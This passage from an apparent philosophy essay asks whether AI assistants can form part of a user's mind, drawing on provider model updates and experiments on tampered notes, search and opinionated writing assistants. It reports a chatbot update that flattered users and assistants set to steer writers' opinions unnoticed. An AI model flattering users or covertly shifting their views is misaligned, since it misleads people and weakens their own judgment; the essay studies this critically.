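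Clark and Chalmers's conditions settle these cases only once we decide whether belief requires past endorsement. If it does, Otto does not believe the entry, because he never accepted it, and Bridget did not believe the 40 per cent figure. If it does not, both held those beliefs. Clark and Chalmers doubted the requirement partly because people may acquire beliefs when someone tampers with their memories. By that reasoning, Bridget acquired her new belief while she was asleep, and the company could have given her a different one.

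The surgeon reply also treats tampering as possible but unusual. A surgeon who secretly altered Inga's memory would commit a serious wrong, but providers alter their models as part of their ordinary work. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year in ChatGPT, and the company tells users that it regularly introduces new models and retires older ones.

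A provider also has its own reasons to make changes. The thumbs-up signal rewarded answers that people liked at the time, and shorter reasoning presumably costs less to run and pleases people who dislike waiting. A provider can make such changes without bad intentions. OpenAI reversed the flattering update within days, and a company that gives poor advice may lose its customers. But a client can be pleased with her pension adviser every month for eight years before she finds out whether the advice was good. Margondai and colleagues include manipulation through the extender among the risks that distinguish an AI extender from a notebook or calculator.

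We can change the surgeon's case to match. Suppose Inga had agreed that a clinic could adjust her memory whenever it thought best, and it did so every few months, guided partly by how contented its patients felt the next morning. If it changed the museum's address, she would still believe the new address and walk there. So the reply seems to survive as a defence of *belief*, even when a company has permission and an incentive to change what she believes. But suppose the clinic changed her view on whether to sell her flat. She would hold the new view and act on it, but few people would say that she had judged the matter. Like Gertler's Elsa, who held beliefs that a demon had formed, Inga would have a belief that came from somebody else's judgment.

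Companies also influence beliefs inside the head, as when advertising teaches a person to prefer a brand of coffee, so the defender can fairly ask why influence through an assistant should be any different. One answer is that people can recognize an advertisement and discount it, but do not scrutinize a recommendation from a source they already treat as their own memory.

### Vetting what comes from a shared space

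Kim Sterelny objects that outside tools sit in a shared space where others may deceive their users. A creature can safely use its own memory without checking where each item came from, but it needs ways to vet what it perceives, such as comparing one sense with another or considering who sent the signal. An assistant's answers reach the user through her senses, so she has reason to vet them too rather than endorse them automatically.

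Otto could nearly ignore this, since few people would bother to forge entries in his notebook, but Bridget cannot, because her assistant's provider has both the means and reasons to change it. Clark replied to Sterelny that people's checking habits are a good guide to how vulnerable a source normally is. But Bridget formed her habits with a model that no longer exists and kept them with its successor because the screen looked the same. Her trust may have been reasonable in February and unreasonable in March, though she did nothing different.

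She could ask ChatGPT which model is active, and OpenAI says it will tell her. The answer would show her that the model had been replaced, but not how the new one differed. It would not have helped in April 2025, because the flattering version had the same name as the one before it. Even a careful user might have found nothing wrong, since OpenAI's automated tests looked good and its trial users were pleased.

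Many users can also notice a change to the shared space, an advantage that Sterelny's argument leaves out. Within two days of the April update, OpenAI could see from early use and users' feedback that the model was behaving badly, and people who had never met could compare their conversations online. If a surgeon altered Inga's private memory, no other patient would have the same memory to compare with hers. Vetting by many people may work better than vetting by one, though it would probably catch crude flattery sooner than a shift from recommending shares to recommending bonds, which looks to each user like advice about her own circumstances.

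Sterelny's argument gives users a reason not to endorse an assistant's answers automatically, which is a condition for the assistant to count as part of their minds. Some users will endorse them automatically anyway, so the argument does not prove that an assistant can never be part of a mind.

### Maintainability

The trust-and-glue conditions do not require the resource to stay the same. If someone replaced Otto's notebook every night with another in similar handwriting, he would still consult it constantly, reach it easily and accept what he read. Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, addresses this gap by proposing a further condition called maintainability. The person must keep evaluating whether the outside part is reliable, trustworthy and accessible for as long as it belongs to the system. If it fails, she must expel it, which ends the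 extended system.

Oliveira thinks Clark and Chalmers tacitly assumed something like this, because otherwise approving once would be enough forever. He worries mainly about AI systems whose goals come to conflict with those of their users. He cites research in which recommendation systems changed people's musical preferences without being designed to. In such a system, he says, humans may become mere passengers in decisions. He therefore wants the external part to be designed to depend on the human one and to have an off-switch before anyone starts using it. Until people understand AI better, he would rather they did not couple their minds with it at all.

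On this account Bridget's assistant would not be part of her mind, at least for pensions, because she no longer evaluates it. This result suits anyone who doubts that she changed her mind overnight. But the condition conflicts with automatic endorsement if she has to scrutinise every answer. On a more workable reading, she would accept most answers and review the assistant from time to time, perhaps against a dated copy of its main recommendations and the reasons for them. She would then have seen the figure fall from 80 to 40 and could have asked why.

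Oliveira's maintainability condition also lets the biological person decide what belongs to her mind. Rupert noted that past endorsement gives her the same kind of authority, and thought this made the outside resource look like something she uses rather than part of her mind. Oliveira could accept this, since he wants the human part to stay in control, but his condition then makes an extended assistant very similar to an ordinary adviser whom a client may dismiss.

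The off-switch also gives Bridget less control than it seems to. She can stop using the assistant, but she cannot keep the old version. In April 2025 OpenAI itself evaluated the model, judged it unsatisfactory and restored the previous version. One of Oliveira's reviewers asked what would happen if the AI system were the part that did the maintaining. Oliveira answered with a hierarchy that puts the human on top, but didn't say which human. With a commercial assistant, people working for the provider do most of the evaluating.

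### Whether altering the assistant wrongs its user

So far the provider's power has counted as a reason to doubt that the assistant is part of Bridget, but some philosophers reason in the other direction. If a device is part of a person, then anyone who interferes with it interferes with that person, whoever owns the device. J. Adam Carter and Orestis Palermos argued in 2016 that, if thinking can extend into devices, deliberately compromising someone's computer could be a personal assault and not just damage to property. *The ethics of extension* (Stronge 2026) quotes Chalmers making a similar point, that stealing a phone would be "more akin to assault" than to theft.

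Unlike a thief, a provider that changes an assistant is changing something it owns and runs. Will Stronge, who heads the Autonomy Institute, objects to this. Chalmers compares Google with books, cars and heating, as another technology people have come to rely on. Stronge answers that Google is a private company that profits continuously from that reliance, and he asks what it means to pay a monthly rent for access to part of one's own mind.

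If Bridget's assistant is part of her, replacing its model on Monday night looks like a wrong whether or not the new advice is better. By the same reasoning, restoring the earlier GPT-4o in April 2025 would look like a wrong too. OpenAI consulted users about neither the flattering update nor its removal, and some of them had presumably grown used to the flattery in those few days. Yet it seems mistaken to treat the two changes alike. The assault view can allow that some interference is justified, as emergency surgery is, but the justification would have to come from the effects on users, which an embedded theorist can weigh just as well.

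The view also has trouble explaining responsibility. Suppose share prices rise sharply and the move to bonds costs Bridget £30,000. If the replacement was an assault on her mind, she is its victim and should not have to answer for the loss. But if the new model became part of her as soon as it took over, she made the decision herself. A defender can accept both claims by saying that a person may act on beliefs that someone has wrongfully planted in her, but the defender then concedes again that the judgment came from elsewhere.

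Bye and Kuhlmann's argument from liberty rests on a weaker premise, that an outside resource someone repeatedly relies on to work through ideas may be participating in her thinking. Restricting such a resource then restricts the conditions under which she thinks, so an institution needs a stronger justification for doing this than for changing an ordinary product. They appeal to cognitive liberty, the right to control one's own thinking without interference, and argue that a company that acts unilaterally on a system people rely on owes them an account of what it is changing, whose thinking this affects, why, and how they can consent or object. They also point out that the company making the change usually decides whether any such right applies.

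Bye and Kuhlmann say their claim holds even if the assistant only supports thinking from outside. This makes the claim easier to accept, but also less dependent on the extended mind thesis. Suppose a bank replaced Bridget's human adviser with a colleague who wrote to her under the same name. She would have a serious complaint, even though nobody thinks the adviser was part of her mind. People who rely on advice should be told when its source changes, and the duty to tell them seems to explain most of what was wrong with the April update and the silent replacement of Bridget's model.

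Bye and Kuhlmann are most concerned about people who find sustained conversation with AI helpful, including many neurodivergent users. They say that when such users objected to losing GPT-4o, commentators treated this as a symptom of dependency rather than as testimony about a loss. They add that an assistant's saved memory preserves a model of the user but not the working environment she built up over a long exchange. This is a reasonable criticism of OpenAI's assurance that a user's background carries over. Bridget, for example, got the opposite advice even though all her notes had carried over.

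Some changes that users did not choose may give them a larger part in their decisions. In the week of the GPT-5 launch, Willison pointed to a recent post in which OpenAI said that ChatGPT should not answer a question such as "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", but should ask questions and help the person weigh the pros and cons. OpenAI said new behaviour for such decisions was coming. Some judgments that ChatGPT had been making for users would then become judgments that users made with its advice. Casey Fiesler, a professor whom Willison cites, called the matter ethically complicated, and Willison added that people who already relied on the model for life advice could find its sudden loss unpleasant. The liberty argument gives them a claim to notice and an explanation, but it does not obviously give them a right to keep receiving verdicts.

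Governments can change an assistant too. Bye and Kuhlmann report that Chinese rules made in 2026 prohibit companies from engineering emotional dependence, and that major platforms responded by removing companion features altogether, which cut millions of users off from their past conversations. A right enforceable only against the provider would not have protected these users.

Stronge's proposals go beyond notice. He wants societies to treat the tools of thought as shared infrastructure, with publicly funded development, cooperative ownership and democratic oversight of design, much as some cities own their water or electricity supply. He also takes up Seth Lazar's idea of AI agents that run on the user's own equipment and answer only to her. Not all of these remedies reduce third-party control. A public agency that ran Bridget's assistant would have different incentives from a company,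 but it could still replace the model without her consent, and she would have only one vote among millions on the decision.

Bridget could prevent others from changing her assistant only by running the model on her own computer. This is already possible to a degree. On 5 August 2025, two days before it withdrew GPT-4o, OpenAI released two models that organisations can run on their own infrastructure. With such a copy, Bridget could decide when to change models, and could ask both the old one and the new one about her pension first. But she would have to learn about new tax rules elsewhere, since nobody would be updating her copy.

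## Experiments on mistaking outside information for one's own

Sterelny and Clark disagreed partly about how carefully people check outside sources. Psychologists can test this by tampering with a source and seeing who notices.

### A word that was never on the list

In *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation*, Risko, Kelly and colleagues (2019) gave 72 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada a memory test. Each student listened to about 20 unrelated words, one every four seconds, and typed them into a computer file. The screen then went dark for 30 seconds while the student counted backwards by sevens. When the screen came back on, the student wrote down the words with the file in view and rated, from 0 to 100 per cent, how confident they were that each had been on the list. After three normal rounds, a researcher at another computer added a word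 to the file during the counting in the fourth.

All 72 students wrote the extra word down. When it was in the middle of the list, their average confidence in it was 79 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for the words they had heard. When it was at the top, it was 46 per cent. The researchers then asked whether anything had stood out about the final list, and 86 per cent of those with the word in the middle gave no sign of having noticed it. Even after hearing that someone might have added a word, only 28 per cent of this group could pick it out, compared with 53 per cent of those who had it at the top. Guessing would have been right about 5 per cent of the time.

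The first of these figures exaggerates how trusting the students were. Nineteen wrote the word down but gave it no confidence, perhaps because they thought the task was to copy the file. By a stricter measure, 42 per cent of the students with the word in the middle, and 25 per cent of those with it at the top, were completely sure of it and mentioned nothing odd afterwards. This experiment bears on the condition of automatic endorsement. A large minority endorsed the file's contents automatically, while many others had doubts that they kept to themselves.

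In a second experiment, with 40 students, the researchers took the file away after the fourth round and asked the students to say from memory which words had been on the last list. They said yes to the added word 60 per cent of the time, to the genuine words 66 per cent of the time, and to completely new words only 2.5 per cent of the time. In a third experiment, with 120 students, the gap between added and genuine words was wider. Between 45 and 50 per cent said yes to the added word, depending on its position, compared with 70 per cent for the genuine words.

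This memory was partly accurate. The students had come across the added word about a minute earlier, so it should have seemed familiar, but they were wrong about where they had come across it. In the third experiment they also said yes to 35 per cent of the words from the previous list, which suggests that they easily lost track of which list a word came from.

People who expect to have their notes also seem to remember less of what is in them. In *Offloading information to an external store increases false recall*, Lu, Kelly and Risko (2020) compared people who could rely on a written list with people who knew they would not have it. Those who relied on the list recalled fewer of its words and more often "recalled" words that had never been on it, so they were in a poor position to notice tampering.

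Pereira, Kelly and colleagues (2021), in *On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation*, repeated the added-word experiment and tested whether a warning would help.

| Participants | The warning | Accepted the added word without the warning | Accepted it with the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 students, who judged each word in turn | After the first added word, the researchers told them what they had done and then added another | 94% | 72% |
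| 80 people online, who wrote the words down | The same | 78% | 41% |
| 160 people online, who wrote the words down | Half heard that they would not have the file during the test, though in fact they did | 66% | 44% |

Another 80 people in the second experiment heard nothing about the tampering, and their acceptance fell only from 65 to 58 per cent. Those who were warned still wrote down about 90 per cent of the genuine words checked for comparison, so the warning did not make them suspicious of everything. They also reported relying on the file as much as the unwarned group did. This is a little different from Clark's picture, in which a person who grows wary of a source begins to treat it as something outside her. These people kept using the file and became better at vetting single entries, much as someone who knows she mixes up dates might double-check a birthday without ceasing to trust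 her memory.

The second warning might work differently. Pereira and colleagues suggest that people who expected to lose the file tried harder to memorise the words, or that its unexpected return made them suspicious.

The experimenters arranged for constant use and easy access, so the results don't show whether people meet those conditions in ordinary life. They are more informative about past endorsement. Every student had consciously accepted all but one of the entries in the file, and most could not tell which one they hadn't accepted. Someone who defends the extended mind without requiring past endorsement has to say that these students believed the word was on the list while they were still counting backwards, before they had seen it.

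The results fit Sterelny's warning about shared spaces fairly well, because the file was open to interference and few people guarded against it. But Clark could reply that the students behaved sensibly. Strangers rarely add words to people's shopping lists, and people who checked every line of their own notes would lose most of the benefit of writing them. The experiment is also unlike taking advice in ways that matter, because the students had no stake in whether a word was on the list and nobody asked them to form a view.

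### Searching the internet and feeling knowledgeable

In 2015, Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil published nine experiments on a different confusion, between what people know and what they can look up. In the basic design, some people searched the internet for explanations, and everyone then rated how well they could answer questions on unrelated subjects. For example, someone who had looked up how a boiler works might rate herself better able to explain the tides. People who had searched rated themselves higher than people who had not, even when both groups had spent the same time on the same content. The effect appeared even when the search had turned up nothing useful.

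Fisher and his colleagues ruled out general overconfidence as an explanation and checked that participants were not reading the question as "how well could you explain this with a computer?" They also asked how active participants expected their brains to be while answering, and those who had searched expected more activity.

Ward (2021) reports eight experiments in *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own*, with 1,917 participants and general-knowledge questions. Those who answered with Google's help became more confident in their own memory and thinking than those who answered unaided, and they expected to do better on a later test without Google. Some believed they had remembered answers they had just found. In the sixth experiment, Ward made the search results take 25 seconds to appear. According to PsyPost's *People attribute information they found online to their own memory*,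 people who used this slow version were no more confident than people who had not searched, and did not expect to do better later.

Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, have since reproduced the effect across four experiments, in which people who searched for explanations rated themselves higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. A well-known 2011 paper reported that hard questions make people think of computers, but *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”* describes a replication that could not confirm this. That claim is separate from Fisher's and Ward's, but the failure to confirm it is a reason to prefer findings that several groups have repeated.

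The slow search is relevant to the condition of easy access, since 25 seconds is a long wait for something one supposedly already knows. A defender of extension could say that fast search was part of the person's thinking and the delay broke the connection. An embedded theorist could say that the delay gave people time to search their memories, find nothing, and realise that the answer was not theirs. Ward's explanation is closer to the second. Both accounts predict the result, so it doesn't favour either.

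Whether these people made a mistake depends on what they were rating. If Bridget says "I know how boilers work" with a phone in her hand, a defender of extension may think she is right. Ward's title assumes that the internet's knowledge is not her own, which is the point in dispute. But if she predicts that she will pass a later test without the internet and then fails it, she is wrong on either view, because the test removes what might have extended her mind. She is also wrong on either view if she expects her brain to be more active than it is. Both predictions are about the biological part of her, so they can be wrong even if Clark and Chalmers were right about extended minds.

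Fisher's use of *unrelated* questions also brings back Rupert's worry about cognitive bloat. After looking up boilers, Bridget feels better informed about tides, which she never looked up. The inflated ratings don't show that people recognize in themselves the surplus beliefs Chalmers was willing to accept, because someone can feel generally able to explain things without holding any particular belief about the moon.

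These experiments used ordinary search engines, which give a person a list of pages to read. Adhikari (2026), in *Doom Researching*, suggests that AI assistants make the illusion stronger, because a fluent answer resembles the user's own reasoning and she may take its clarity for hers. Adhikari has no data, but proposes measuring the gap between perceived and actual knowledge after each exchange. Perceived knowledge rises with the fluency and novelty of the answers and falls when they reveal something the user had not known she was missing. Actual knowledge changes according to

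Kᵃₜ₊₁ = Kᵃₜ + γₛSₜ + γₑEₜ − δₒOₜ

where Kᵃ is actual knowledge, t counts the exchanges, S is the effort the user puts into drawing ideas together, E is her effort to recall or explain things herself, and O is how much thinking she hands to the assistant in place of her own. The Greek letters are weights that nobody has yet estimated.

The minus sign in front of O means that handing work to the assistant lowers a person's knowledge by definition, so the assistant's contribution can never count as hers. This is a sensible choice for a study of what students retain, and Adhikari proposes comparing people who use AI freely, people who use it in a structured way and people who don't use it. But a large gap between these groups could not be evidence against extension, because the measure excludes extension from the start.

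### Writing with an assistant that takes a side

The experiments on lists and searches concern facts, but a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues concerned opinions. They asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had a writing assistant that suggested text. The researchers had set the assistant, which used OpenAI's GPT-3, to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Independent judges found that the posts written with the assistant leaned toward its view. In a survey afterwards, those writers' own answers also leaned toward it.

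The survey results are more interesting than the slant in the text, because accepting a suggestion is quicker than typing, but participants answered the survey without suggestions. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others later found the same shift in experiments with about 2,600 people on other contested public questions. Most participants did not notice that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them. Similar arguments moved people less when they read them as plain text than when they saw them as suggestions while writing. Telling people about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the effect.

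GPT-3 was already old when Jakesch's paper appeared, and today's assistants write far better. This could make their suggestions more persuasive or make people more practised at ignoring them. The experiments also measured opinions within minutes of the writing, so they don't show whether the change lasted.

Automatic endorsement is again at issue, but in a looser sense than with the word lists. A student who copied the added word accepted one item from a file. A writer who lets the assistant finish a sentence may accept the words because they are convenient or good enough, or because she agrees with them. The survey suggests that some writers came to agree with the words they had accepted.

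Otto met the past-endorsement condition by accepting the museum's address before he wrote it down, but the writers put an opinion on the page before they came to hold it. By the time of the survey, the opinion was in their heads. This does little to support extension, because an embedded theorist would also say that the writers now held the opinion. The simplest explanation of how they came to hold it is that the assistant influenced them. People sometimes talk themselves into a position by arguing for it, and the assistant had determined which side the writers would argue.

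The failure of the warnings is the hardest part to interpret. Bridget's sentence about her father seemed to be hers if she would stand by it after learning of the software's other suggestion. The writers in Williams-Ceci's experiments who heard about the bias afterwards did, on average, stand by their views. They might have considered the arguments and found them convincing, which would make their views something like advised judgments. Or it might be hard for people to subtract an influence they never noticed, just as many of Pereira's participants accepted a second added word after hearing about the first. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to ask the writers for their reasons and then undermine those reasons one at a time. Writers who had judged for themselves should change their minds when their reasons failed.

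### Whether the result feels like one's own

People seem to notice when an assistant produces most of their text. *AI may blunt our thinking skills* (Frankel, 2025) describes a study by Nataliya Kos'myna of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and her colleagues, which had not yet been peer reviewed. They asked 54 people to write essays on questions such as whether having too many choices is a problem. Some used ChatGPT, some used Google's search engine and some used no tools. The ChatGPT users later found it harder to quote from their own essays and reported the weakest sense that the essays were theirs.

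Fiona Draxler and colleagues had found something similar in 2024, in two smaller studies with 30 and 96 participants. People did not feel they owned text that a language model had written for them, but they did not publicly name the AI as an author either. The more influence they had on the text, the more they felt it was theirs. Personalising the text to sound like them did not change the pattern.

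These findings seem to point the opposite way from the writing experiments, but the assistants did different amounts of the writing. Jakesch's participants received suggestions as they wrote a post and came to share the assistant's opinion, while Draxler's received finished text and kept some distance from it. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo's scale of depth, which places finished texts at the shallow end and single words deeper, fits this pattern quite well. Smaller contributions are harder for writers to tell apart from their own and give them less reason to ask whose they are.

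A feeling of ownership is therefore a poor guide to who did the judging. A manager may feel little attachment to a letter that ChatGPT drafted, even though she had already decided exactly what it should say. A writer who absorbed the assistant's opinion phrase by phrase feels that it has always been hers, though she may not have judged the matter herself, or not fully. Leggett's attachment to her implant was unreliable evidence of where her mind ended for much the same reason.

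Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun at the University of Pennsylvania studied what people produce rather than what they feel. According to Frankel, they asked 1,100 volunteers to research how to plant a vegetable garden, using either a web search or ChatGPT, and then write advice on it. The ChatGPT users' essays tended to be shorter and contain fewer references to facts. Melumad and Yun thought this showed that people learn more passively when a system compiles the material for them. The experiment also shows that people can write advice in their own words even when the assistant has largely shaped it.

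### Integration or a mistake about the source

Experiments can show that people accept what a resource supplies with little scrutiny. Concluding that the resource is part of their minds also requires the claim that the trust-and-glue conditions are sufficient. Rupert, Adams and Aizawa deny that claim, though they agree that people rely heavily on their notes. Both they and Clark would have predicted that students accept an added word, so the result would not count against either view, however many students did.

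The same results also occur where nobody would suggest that the outside source is part of the person's mind. Risko and colleagues compare theirs with an experiment in which people watched a crime, picked the culprit from a line-up, and later saw a doctored record showing that they had picked someone else. The record influenced what they reported remembering. Misleading remarks by other people can also alter a witness's memory, so the fact that a false entry in a file can become a memory doesn't distinguish the file from a stranger's remark.

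A defender of extension could answer that the students' results are what successful integration would look like from outside. Otto goes straight from his notebook to the street without forming a belief about the notebook, and the students went straight from the file to the answer. Risko and colleagues remark that the external store seemed to give rather smooth access to the internal one, since the added word passed into the students' own memories. People don't normally know which part of the brain a memory comes from either, and nobody takes this as a sign that something has gone wrong.

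On the other reading, the students were wrong about where the word came from, and calling this integration makes a mistake sound like an achievement. They would have rejected the word if they had known that a researcher typed it. That is true, but people would also reject false memories that arise inside the head if they knew where those came from, and such memories are still part of a person's mind. Being wrong about a source is therefore compatible with extension, but it isn't evidence for extension, because Otto knew that he had a notebook and that he had written in it.

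The file may have worked as part of the student's memory, and she may also have been wrong about who put the word there. Which description we use hardly matters for a list of unrelated words, but it matters more for opinions. A writer who has taken on the assistant's view of social media may now hold it sincerely, defend it and vote accordingly without knowing that it began with a setting chosen by a researcher. Counting the assistant as part of her mind would make the view hers in one sense, but she already holds it, and she still wouldn't know how she came by it.

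Kos'myna's team recorded people's brain activity while they wrote essays, and found the lowest connectivity between brain regions in those using ChatGPT and the highest in those working unaided. This doesn't show whether some of the thinking had moved into the machine or the ChatGPT users had simply thought less, since either would be expected to reduce brain activity. People who first wrote an essay alone and then revisited the subject with ChatGPT kept their high connectivity, which is at least some evidence that the order matters.

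Clark told Frankel that thinking about a subject before using AI makes a huge difference to people's essays. He also advised users to be less trusting: "Treat it like a colleague that sometimes has great ideas". By his own test, an assistant treated this way would not be part of the user's mind. He evidently doesn't think a good partnership with AI has to be like Otto's with his notebook. The experiments support his advice whether or not the extended-mind thesis is true, since people who had a reason to check their own file were most likely to find the word that did not belong there.
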